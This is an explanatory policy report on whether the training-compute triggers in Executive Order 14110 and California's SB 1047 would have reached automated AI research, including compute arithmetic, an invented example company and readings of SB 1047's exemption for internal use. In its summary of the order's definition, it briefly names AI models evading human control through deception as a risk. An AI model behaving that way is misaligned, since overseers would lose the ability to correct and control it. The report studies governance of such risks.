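# Would the training-compute triggers in Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047 have reached automated AI research?

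## What were the triggers, and what does automated AI research consist of?

Executive Order 14110 and California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) were American attempts, in 2023 and 2024, to put legal duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Both identified those developers mainly by numerical thresholds, the triggers discussed here. A company owed duties once the computing used to train a model, or the capacity of the company's machines, passed a fixed amount. SB 1047 also took the price of the computing into account.

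AI companies have begun to hand parts of their research to AI. A research agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it plan, write code, launch experiments and read the results. Automated AI research is AI research and engineering in which such agents do a large share of the work. The triggers best fit a company that trains one very large model and then releases it. Automated research is more scattered, and much of it is internal use, meaning that the company runs the model on its own premises for its own purposes, whether or not outsiders ever see it.

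Neither measure is in force, so any answer about what the triggers would have reached has to rest on their text. The wording is clear enough to settle some questions, but others depend on how an agency or a court would have interpreted it, which nobody can now find out.

### The two measures and their thresholds

President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Most of the order dealt with other matters, from privacy to the effects of AI on workers. The triggers are in section 4.2 of the official text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). That section required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

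Companies had to report if they were developing or showed an intent to develop a "potential dual-use foundation model". The order used "dual-use foundation model" to mean a large general model that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The reports covered current and planned training, the ownership and protection of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out flaws and dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. Section 4.2(a) gave the government no power to block a model.

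The figures in section 4.2(b) of the order were temporary. They were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for models and clusters, which the Secretary was then to update regularly. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. On 11 September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have replaced the single survey with quarterly notices. A company would have had to notify the bureau if it conducted, or planned to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations.

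That wording differs from the order's in a way that matters for research. The order's threshold applies to a model "that was trained using" more than a set amount of compute, while the proposed rule's applies to a training run. The bureau also defined training broadly, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and expressly included fine-tuning. The proposal is not quite consistent, however, because its explanatory part refers to a training run for a dual-use foundation model, while its operative clause has "any AI model". The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that all or virtually all models in use fell below the 10^26 threshold. The rule was still a proposal when the order was revoked.

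SB 1047 would have gone further than the executive order, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, after the California Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) placed its duties on the developer of a "covered model", meaning a model above the bill's compute and cost thresholds. Before training began, the developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol. Further duties would have applied before certain uses of the finished model. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of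 the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. Many of the duties extended to a "covered model derivative", meaning certain copies of a covered model, whether unmodified, modified, fine-tuned or combined with other software.

Both measures counted operations, meaning single arithmetic steps on a chip, whether on whole numbers or decimals. The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros.

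| Measure | What passes the line | Operations | Cost condition | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b) | A trained model | More than 10^26 | None | Report to the federal government |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b) | A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 | None | Report to the federal government |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b) | A computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 per second | None | Report existence, location and power |
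| Commerce Department's proposed rule, 2024 | Any training run | More than 10^26 | None | Quarterly notice, then answers to questions |
| Commerce Department's proposed rule, 2024 | A computing cluster | Capacity above 10^20 per second | None | Quarterly notice, then answers to questions |
| SB 1047 | A trained model | More than 10^26 | More than $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown, audits, incident reports |
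| SB 1047 | A model made by fine-tuning a covered model | At least 3 × 10^25 | More than $10 million | The same, as a covered model in its own right |
| SB 1047 | A computing cluster | Capacity of at least 10^20 per second | None | Checks on customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model |

A model had to pass both the operations figure and the dollar figure to count as covered under SB 1047. The developer would reasonably assess the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. If Newsom had signed the bill, the operations figures in the table, including 10^26, would have applied until 1 January 2027, after which a state agency would have set new ones each year. If the agency missed that date, the old figures would have stayed until it acted. The $100 million and $10 million conditions would have remained, adjusted yearly for inflation from 2026.

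Section 4.2(c) of the order used the same figure when it told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models on their machines. Those rules would not apply when an American company trains its own models.

### Why lawmakers counted training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Both measures were concerned with what a model might help someone do, such as build a weapon or attack a power grid. They used training compute as a stand-in because a developer can roughly estimate it before training, when nobody can yet measure what the model can do.

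*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) supports compute thresholds in large part because a training run's compute can be estimated before the run begins. Companies already make this estimate because big runs are expensive and need careful planning, so duties such as guarding the weights against theft can start on the first day of training. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test. A cloud provider can also confirm how much computing a customer used without looking at the customer's code or data.

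To link training compute to danger, Heim and Koessler rely on scaling laws, the regular relationships that researchers have measured between training compute and a model's loss, its error in predicting data. More compute brings lower loss, and lower loss tends to bring more capability. This makes the threshold hard to evade, because with a given design and training method, a developer who cuts the compute gets a weaker model. The threshold also excludes small firms because reaching it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, counting only the final training run and assuming chips rent for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. At that total, a model could pass 10^26 operations and still fall below SB 1047's cost threshold.

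They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, and each of these links is loose. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do should then decide which precautions the developer must take beyond a few basic ones. The order comes close to this design, because crossing its threshold triggered reporting requirements. SB 1047 attached heavier duties to the same threshold, although its central duty, to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, still depended on what the particular model could do.

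Heim and Koessler advise regulators to count only pre-training, the large initial run, and to leave out fine-tuning and other later improvements. They knew that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They left them out because the scaling laws describe pre-training, because developers fine-tune the same model over and over, and because fine-tuning took little compute, usually around 1% of the amount used in pre-training and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. The last reason is weaker when agents do the research, since a company with tireless agents and a great deal of computing power has less reason to keep fine-tuning small.

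The other assumption concerns how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a given level of capability requires. As it rises, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler call this natural progress, as opposed to evasion, and expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They were partly answering Hooker, who had warned in 2024 that such thresholds could soon become obsolete. They propose revising the number and adding other measures. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) also recommends a mechanism for updating a compute threshold. The order and SB 1047 each had such a mechanism on paper. How fast officials would have had to use it depends on how fast methods improve, which automated research might change.

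### Two rules for counting operations

Two rules of thumb cover nearly all the arithmetic needed to apply the triggers to a real or imagined company. One is that a language model with N parameters in use performs about 2 × N operations to process each token, which is a word or piece of a word. It does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The Commerce Department's proposed rule would also have counted a multiplication and an addition performed together as two operations.

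Inference is running a trained model to produce output without changing its weights. For a model with N weights, it takes 2 × N operations per token. Training takes about 6 × N operations per token. The model first processes each token as it does in inference, which takes 2 × N operations. The training software then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight should change, and this backward pass takes about 4 × N more.

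Training compute ≈ 6 × N × number of training tokens

Inference compute ≈ 2 × N × number of tokens processed

Training a model with 10^11 active parameters on 10^13 tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. After training, the model needs 2 × 10^11 operations to process each token, about a third as many as it needed to train on one.

The phrase "in use" is there because many large models send each token through only part of their network. Idle parts add to the model's size but not to the count. The rules also leave out some work, chiefly the comparison of each token with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of compute when the text is very long. They are also less exact for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model first produces attempts at a task, using only as much compute per token as inference does, and then adjusts its weights according to how well the attempts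 went. For most purposes, these errors are small compared with the gaps between model generations. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that the exact method of measurement was not critical because the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

### The parts of automated AI research

Agents do most of the hour-to-hour work in automated AI research. The company loads many copies of a trained model onto its chips and gives each copy a task, such as finding out why a training run became unstable. The agent reads the code and earlier results, plans and writes a change, tests it, checks the outcome and tries again. However long this goes on, it is inference, which leaves the weights of the model behind the agents unchanged.

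Many of the tests that the agents launch, however, are training runs. Researchers rarely test a new idea in a full-size run first. They train one small model with the change and one without it, compare the two, and repeat the comparison at a few larger sizes to see whether the gain holds up. Agents do the same but run more of these experiments. Each run produces a model in the literal sense, with its own weights, which the company will probably delete within days.

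The company can also improve the agents by fine-tuning them, which means training an already trained model further to adjust its weights. The agents' research produces good data for this, namely records of which attempts succeeded, scored automatically by whether the code ran or the experiment beat the baseline. The agents then return to work with changed weights, and the records of that work can be used for another round of fine-tuning.

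At some point the work produces a successor, a later model that research agents helped to design, train or supply with data. A successor can come from a new full-size training run for which agents wrote the code and chose the settings, or from distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The student is often smaller and cheaper to run, and it can gain much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the training compute.

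Finally, the agents may find better methods, such as a cleaner way to filter data or a network design that learns faster. Such a finding is knowledge, with no weights, parameters or operation count, though it changes how many operations every later model needs. It may also be the most valuable thing the agents produce, since better methods lead to better successor models, which in turn make better agents.

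AI research is already partly automated in 2026. In September, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate for February was below 1%. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings from its own models, and people still supervised the work, so deciding what counts as "led" involves a good deal of judgement. The large increase over six months is harder to dismiss than the exact percentage.

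The evidence on the separate skills is older and more public. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results using its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. Reproducing a paper requires less than writing one, but it involves much of a research agent's routine work. The essay also cites a finding by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

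The closest outside look at how AI assistance affects a company's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

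If that last finding is right, it matters for the triggers, because capability at this company improved faster for reasons that a count of training operations would not show. But the evidence has real gaps. The estimated speed-up runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, and AI does best on such tasks. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. Outsiders cannot check the factor of two. It is still reasonable to conclude that agents were doing a substantial share of AI research at one leading company by the autumn of 2026, and that their work was having some effect on the pace of research there.

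### An example company

The triggers are numerical, but companies do not publish figures for each part of this work. This report therefore uses an invented company, with numbers fixed in advance so that every trigger is applied to the same facts. The company is based in California and uses its research agents only internally. The agents run on a general base model trained on text and code, so the order's lower threshold for biological data does not apply.

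| Part of the work | Fixed numbers | What they come to |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3 × 10^26 operations of training compute; 2 × 10^11 parameters in use | About 2.5 × 10^14 training tokens |
| Running agents | 200,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each | About 4 × 10^18 operations a second, or 1.3 × 10^26 a year |
| Experiments | 1,000 a year at 2 × 10^23 operations each | 2 × 10^26 operations a year |
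| Fine-tuning | Five rounds at 10^25 operations each | 5 × 10^25 operations |
| Distilled student | 10^11 parameters in use; 10^13 tokens written by the teacher | About 6 × 10^24 operations of training |
| Better method | Cuts the training compute for a given capability fivefold | A model equal to the base model for 6 × 10^25 operations |

The right-hand column follows from the two counting rules. At 50 tokens a second each, 200,000 agents generate ten million tokens a second. Each token takes 2 × (2 × 10^11), or 4 × 10^11, operations, so the agents use 4 × 10^18 operations a second. The yearly total multiplies this by about 31.5 million seconds, assuming that the agents never stop.

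A single experiment would use 2 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a model of ten billion parameters on a little over three trillion tokens. That is a substantial experiment by university standards, but it takes less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the base model. Each round of fine-tuning uses about 3% of the base model's training compute, well inside the range that Heim and Koessler reported for real models in 2024. The five rounds together use about 17%, slightly above that range.

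Over a year, the agents together use more than 10^26 operations, and so do the experiments together. But each experiment uses less than 1/500 of that amount, and running the agents does not in itself train a model.

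## Would the model behind the research agents have been covered?

Both measures would have covered the example company's base model, even though nobody outside the company uses it. Their duties depended on the compute used in training, not on whether the model was released. The question is harder for a company whose agents run on a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, or on a model that somebody else trained.

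### The order's reporting duty

The order's official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), placed the reporting duty on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models, whether or not they sold them or let outsiders use them. The reports also had to cover possession of the weights, which a company has even if it hasn't released the model.

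Section 3(k) of the order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and can be used in many contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

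The base model, with 2 × 10^11 parameters in use and training on text and code, easily meets the technical parts of the definition. Its specifications do not establish whether it is dangerous, but a model that can write and debug research code is a strong candidate for the example about software flaws. The word "potential" also matters, because a company reporting a model it was still planning would not yet have results from danger tests.

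The order does not make clear whether a model had to meet this definition as well as pass 10^26 operations. Section 4.2(b) required reports for "any model" above that figure, which suggests that passing it was enough. But Section 4.2(a) refers throughout to dual-use foundation models, and the Commerce Department said in the Federal Register that its proposed rule was meant for dual-use foundation models that also met the technical conditions. The difference would have mattered to a company with a huge but narrow model, such as one for weather forecasting. A general model that can do AI research would probably have had to be reported under either reading.

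Timing is a smaller difficulty. A company would have had a weak argument that it did not have to report anything until its training compute passed the order's threshold, which the example company would have reached a third of the way through training. The threshold did refer to a model already trained, but the same section required information about planned training, and that requirement would have meant little if a model counted only after passing the threshold.

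The proposed rule would have removed the doubt. It would have required quarterly notices, due on 15 January, April, July and October, each covering the next six months. If the example company had planned to start training its base model on 1 September, it would have had to declare the run in its 15 April notice, four and a half months before training began. The Bureau of Industry and Security would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. If the company planned no further runs above the compute threshold, it would have confirmed this in each of the next seven quarters and could then have stopped reporting, even if its agents were still running on the model.

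The January 2024 survey depended more on what the government already knew, because the bureau sent it to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, so a company the bureau had overlooked could have argued that it had no duty to report until asked. That is a real weakness when a company uses its model only internally. The proposed rule would have required every company above the threshold to report without being asked.

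### SB 1047's duties before training

SB 1047's requirements would also have applied before a model was trained. AGORA's copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a developer as a person that "performs the initial training of a covered model". The developer's duties "before beginning to initially train" the model included publishing a redacted copy of its safety and security protocol and sending one to the Attorney General. California would therefore have had written notice of a covered model before training started, whatever the company planned to do with it afterwards.

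In the protocol, the developer would have had to describe how its tests addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill's critical harms included mass casualties from certain weapons and at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks. This requirement bears directly on automated research because it would have made the example company consider, before training its base model, what might happen if the model helped build a successor.

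The base model also exceeds the bill's $100 million cost threshold. Training it with 3 × 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million at Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million per 10^26 operations, so cloud prices would have to fall by more than half to bring it below the threshold. If the company had used the model only internally, it would have avoided a few continuing duties, such as the annual statement of compliance, which applied only while a model was in commercial or public use or available for such use.

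### How many models have passed 10^26

Hardly any company had such a model while the order was in force. The Commerce Department estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters, but the estimate does not separate the two. The department also believed that all or virtually all models in use fell below the model threshold, so the number of companies with a model above it may have been zero.

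The fullest public counts come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models and estimates their training compute. The first model above 10^26 in that database, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. The duty as written could still have covered Grok-3, because xAI must have done much of the training while the order was in force. A duty triggered by release would have covered no publicly known model before the order was revoked.

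A list Epoch AI compiled around mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25 training operations. Only two have estimates above 10^26, and eight have no estimate. The table gives estimates for some of these models, plus one for Grok 4 from a separate Epoch AI summary.

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | About 5 × 10^26 | No margin given |
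| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | Low precision; between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | No figure | Probably above 10^25 |

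When a company discloses too little to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch often estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If its estimate for GPT-4.5 were too low by that much, the model's actual compute would be above the threshold.

Other Epoch figures suggest that GPT-4.5 may belong above the line. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the main training run of GPT-4.5 at around $200 million and the cost of Grok 4 at around $500 million. If both models cost the same per operation, GPT-4.5 took about 2 × 10^26 operations, three times the figure in the table. It is therefore uncertain whether OpenAI had any model above the line in mid-2025. OpenAI would have known, and both measures relied on the developer's own count.

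Companies occasionally disclose whether a model reached 10^26 operations. Willison (2025) reproduces a note by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI. Mollick reports that Anthropic contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and that future models would be much bigger.

In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 operations. Epoch had projected in May 2025 that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. There seems to be no later count. There is little beyond guesswork for the leading models of 2026. Online commentators have suggested about 10^27 operations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, mainly by estimating what the company's chips could have done. The trend is clearer. Epoch AI's *Trends in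 AI* (2026) finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

All these counts leave out models that companies have never revealed. Epoch AI thinks the largest models at any given time are probably publicly known. A model that a company built only to run its research agents and never revealed would be an exception, and no outside count would include it.

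### Research agents on smaller models

An agent can do some AI research without a model trained on more than 10^26 operations. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, a system that proposed ideas in machine learning, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted papers on the results. Sakana ran it on several existing models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that training each of these three took between 3.6 × 10^25 and 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold. The estimate for Llama is the firmest because its developer, Meta, published the model's size and the amount of training data. The papers were weak by professional standards, but the system completed the whole research cycle without a covered model.

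AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, had more practical effect. It used language models to propose changes to computer programs, scored each new program automatically and built on the best ones. One of its improvements sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models and cut their training time by about 1%. AlphaEvolve ran on the small, fast Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many ideas, and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced better ones. Google has not published the training compute of either. Epoch judges that Gemini 2.0 Pro probably passed 10^25 operations but gives no figure, and Flash is not among its 33 models. AlphaEvolve therefore likely did useful AI research with models below the threshold, but this is not proven.

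Models of that size were common. Epoch AI found that, as of September 2025, most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. GPT-4 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of these models were below about 6 × 10^25. Developers had found that extra work after the main training run improved capability more than a bigger run would have. Epoch expected the slow growth in training compute to be temporary, because this later work was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total.

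Suppose the example company had trained its base model with 5 × 10^25 operations and changed nothing else. It would have had no model to report under the order, no training run to declare under the proposed rule and no covered model in California, even though its 200,000 agents did the same work. An earlier draft of SB 1047 might have covered the model because, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee described it, the draft also included any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the compute threshold. The legislature removed this alternative criterion before passing the bill.

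### Whether one large model is enough

The natural reply is that a company doing automated research on this scale will almost always own at least one model above the threshold, which is enough to bring the company to the government's attention. The cost of such research supports this. At Heim and Koessler's price per operation, running the example company's agents for a year would cost about $90 million, more than training a model with 10^26 operations. The clearest evidence of automated research also comes from very large companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

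For 2025 the reply is weaker than it sounds, because only xAI clearly had such a model in the middle of that year. By late 2026 it is much more convincing, because a company whose largest model used a fifth of the threshold would cross it within a year just by keeping pace with the trend.

The two measures also differed in how far they reached beyond a company's covered models. The proposed rule let the bureau ask a reporting company about more than the listed topics, including "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". Officials could have used that power to ask about research agents, even those running on a smaller model. Under SB 1047, a company with one covered model had duties only for that model and its derivatives, not for a separate, smaller model behind its agents.

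The triggers would still not have covered the smaller firm. Training a model of GPT-4o's estimated size would cost about $27 million at the same price, and running 2,000 agents instead of 200,000 would cost under $1 million a year. Such a firm could do a good deal of AI research without passing 10^26 operations, though with a hundredth of the agents it would presumably do much less than the example company.

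A firm can avoid the cost of training a model by paying for access to another company's model or downloading published weights, as Sakana did. If that model was above the threshold, the duties fell on its developer. The order addressed companies developing a model, and SB 1047 addressed whoever performed the initial training or did enough fine-tuning to count as a developer. Neither addressed a customer that only ran the model, however much research its agents did.

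## Would using the model for research inside the company have triggered any duty?

Using the model for research inside the company probably would have triggered duties under SB 1047. The example company's base model was a covered model because of its training compute and cost, and further duties began when a developer first used such a model for anything beyond training and testing. Running research agents on the model most likely counts as such a use, although the wording leaves a company some room to disagree. The executive order had no rule about use, but its reporting duty was broad enough for officials to ask what the agents were doing.

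### The exemption for training and evaluation

Three provisions of SB 1047 depended on what a developer did with its model. Section 22603(b) required the developer to take four precautions before certain uses. Section 22603(c) banned those uses if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Section 22603(h) required the developer to submit a statement to California's Attorney General within 30 days of the first such use.

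All three applied when a developer made the model available for commercial or public use. In the California Legislature's final text, they also applied when the developer itself used the model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation of the covered model", except complying with state or federal law.

Whether this exemption covers research agents depends on how broadly it is read. On a narrow reading, "the covered model" is the model that the company is using, so the exemption applies when agents help to train and test that model but not when they help to build a different one. On a broad reading, research is part of training. Companies train models by running experiments, comparing methods and preparing data, so agents that do these things are engaged in training, whichever model the work is for. The bill defined fine-tuning but not training, which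 leaves some room for the broad reading.

The choice between the two affects most of what the example company's agents do.

| What the agents do | Narrow exemption: work on the base model only | Broad exemption: AI research in general |
|---|---|---|
| Test the base model for dangerous abilities | Exempt | Exempt |
| Prepare data for fine-tuning the base model | Exempt | Exempt |
| Run small experiments on new network designs | Duties apply | Exempt |
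| Write training text for the distilled student | Duties apply | Exempt |
| Look for a better training method for a successor | Duties apply | Exempt |
| Write payroll software for the company | Duties apply | Duties apply |

A company could easily have lost even the broad exemption. If one team had used the model to write payroll software or draft contracts, that purpose would have been unrelated to training, and the duties would have begun. Keeping a powerful model out of ordinary office work would have taken unusual discipline.

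The word "exclusively" could also keep experiments with more than one purpose from being exempt. An experiment that finds a better way to filter data might improve both the next round of fine-tuning and the next full-size model. On the narrow reading, it is not exempt, because only part of its purpose concerns the base model. Many of the example company's 1,000 experiments a year would probably have more than one purpose.

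### Why the narrow reading is stronger

The text favours the narrow reading. The exemption mentions the training of "the" covered model just after a reference to using "a" covered model, so it most naturally means the model in use. A company's lawyer could reply that statutes often treat the singular as including the plural, but the company's difficulty is the word "the", which refers back to a particular model. Where the drafters meant a different model, in section 22603(a)(3)(E), they wrote "another covered model".

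The exemption also has a practical reason. A developer has to run a model to train it and to test whether it is dangerous. If every use required a completed danger assessment, the company could not lawfully run the tests the assessment depends on. No similar reason explains why a company should be free to use an unassessed model to help build a different one.

Section 7 of the bill required courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". The legislature found that future AI could create new threats to public safety "if not properly subject to human controls", which favours reading exemptions narrowly, though the company could cite other findings in favour of innovation. The instruction gives the narrow reading some support, but it does not define "training", and the grammar is better evidence of what that word means.

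The company's best argument is that "related to" is broader than "for". An experiment on a small model is related to the base model's training if its results will guide the next round of fine-tuning. This could protect a company whose agents worked only on improving the base model. Even the narrow reading exempts such work, although agents improving the model they run on are about as direct a case of automated AI research as there is. The exemption would end once the improved agents started working on other projects.

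On either reading, "using" a model almost certainly included using it in-house. Section 22603(j) lists the "development, use, or commercial or public release" of a model separately. The definition of a safety and security protocol also separates operating a model from giving outsiders access to it.

### How the wording changed

Earlier drafts dealt with in-house use differently. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes a version in which developers had to assess a covered model before "using" it. The committee's summary includes no exemption for training or evaluation. But the ban on dangerous models applied only to commercial or public use, so a company could have assessed its model, found an unreasonable risk and carried on using it privately.

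The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noticed this gap in the 3 July version of the bill. It pointed out that the restriction on dangerous models did not mention private or not-for-profit use, so the effect on companies using in-house models was "not clear".

The gap had closed by 22 August. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) compares that day's text with the final bill, and both have the same wording on use in the assessment duty and in the ban. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists only two versions after 3 July and before the final bill, dated 19 and 22 August, so one of them must have extended the ban to private use by removing its limit to commercial and public use. The assessment duty also gained its exemption.

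That history would have weakened a company's claim that the ban concerned only released models, because legislators had removed the words that would have supported it. It is less helpful on research. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, is the most detailed public account of the August changes. It covers changes to enforcement, testing, auditing and much else, but does not list the new wording on use. A court would have found no sign in it that legislators had thought about research on other models.

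Lawyers and officials who summarised the bill often left out in-house use. Winston & Strawn (2024), another law firm, listed the four precautions under the heading "Pre-deployment Obligations" and described the trigger as use "for purposes beyond training or evaluation". That paraphrase omits the words "of the covered model", on which the narrow reading depends. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later described SB 1047's risk assessments as due before "releasing" a model. These summaries have no legal force, but they suggest a company could easily have started its agents without realising it owed an assessment first.

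### How other laws treat internal use

SB 1047's wording was unusual, but other legal texts could also apply to models that a company keeps to itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union could apply to internal deployment, meaning making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. It found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than releasing or selling a system.

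Some of the texts explicitly cover internal use. Two bills in the US Senate and one in Vermont defined a deployer to include anyone who operates an AI system "for internal use", and a third Senate bill had similar wording. Colorado's AI Act, which was enacted, defines deploying a high-risk system as using it, without mentioning where or by whom. The EU's AI Act applies when a provider puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use.

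Stix and colleagues cite neither SB 1047 nor the order for these findings. By their reasoning, SB 1047 would qualify, because use triggered its duties and it listed release separately. An explicit mention of internal use would still have been clearer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says California's later SB 53 expressly deals with models that developers "use for internal purposes".

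The EU's AI Act raises a question similar to the one about SB 1047's exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market or into service. Stix and colleagues argue that this exclusion ends when a company uses a model to develop its successors, because the model is then in service. The example company is in nearly that situation, and their answer matches the narrow reading of SB 1047.

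They also consider Recital 25 of the Act, which appears to exclude models built and used solely for scientific research and development. They answer that a recital is part of the Act's introductory explanation and cannot override a binding article. But Article 2(6), which is binding, contains the same exclusion, and this weakens their answer. A European court would then have to decide whether a company's work on its next commercial model is scientific research, much as a Californian court would have had to decide whether such work was training.

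The review is evidence only of which interpretations the legal wording can support. Stix and colleagues read most of the texts when they were still bills, and say they are not recommending the broader interpretations.

### What the company would have had to do

If the exemption was narrow, the example company would have had to do four things before its agents started their first experiment on another model.

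The company would first have had to assess whether the base model was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", and to record its tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The drafters seem to have had released models in mind, because the company would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. It is unclear when the five years would start for a model that never becomes available.

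The third precaution was to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place against critical harm. The bill let the developer choose the safeguards, which for research agents might include limits on their access to the internet, the model's weights and the controls of large training runs.

Finally, the company would have had to take reasonable care that people could accurately trace the model's actions, and any critical harm resulting from them, back to the model. JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047* singled out this requirement as one that "could be particularly impactful". The example company's agents write ten million tokens a second, or roughly 3.5 terabytes a day at about four bytes a token, which a company of this kind could log without much difficulty. It would be harder to trace a fault in a later model to one of the thousands of code changes that agents had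 made, revised and merged. The bill would have eased this duty somewhat by requiring tracing only "to the extent reasonably possible".

The company would next have had to send the Attorney General a statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. If the agents had begun this work on 1 March, the statement would have been due by 31 March. It had to cover the critical harms that the model might cause, the outcome of the assessment, the risk that the company's protocol was inadequate, and how the signing officer had checked compliance. It did not have to say what the company was using the model for, so the Attorney General could have known that a dangerous model was in use without knowing that 200,000 copies of it were doing AI research.

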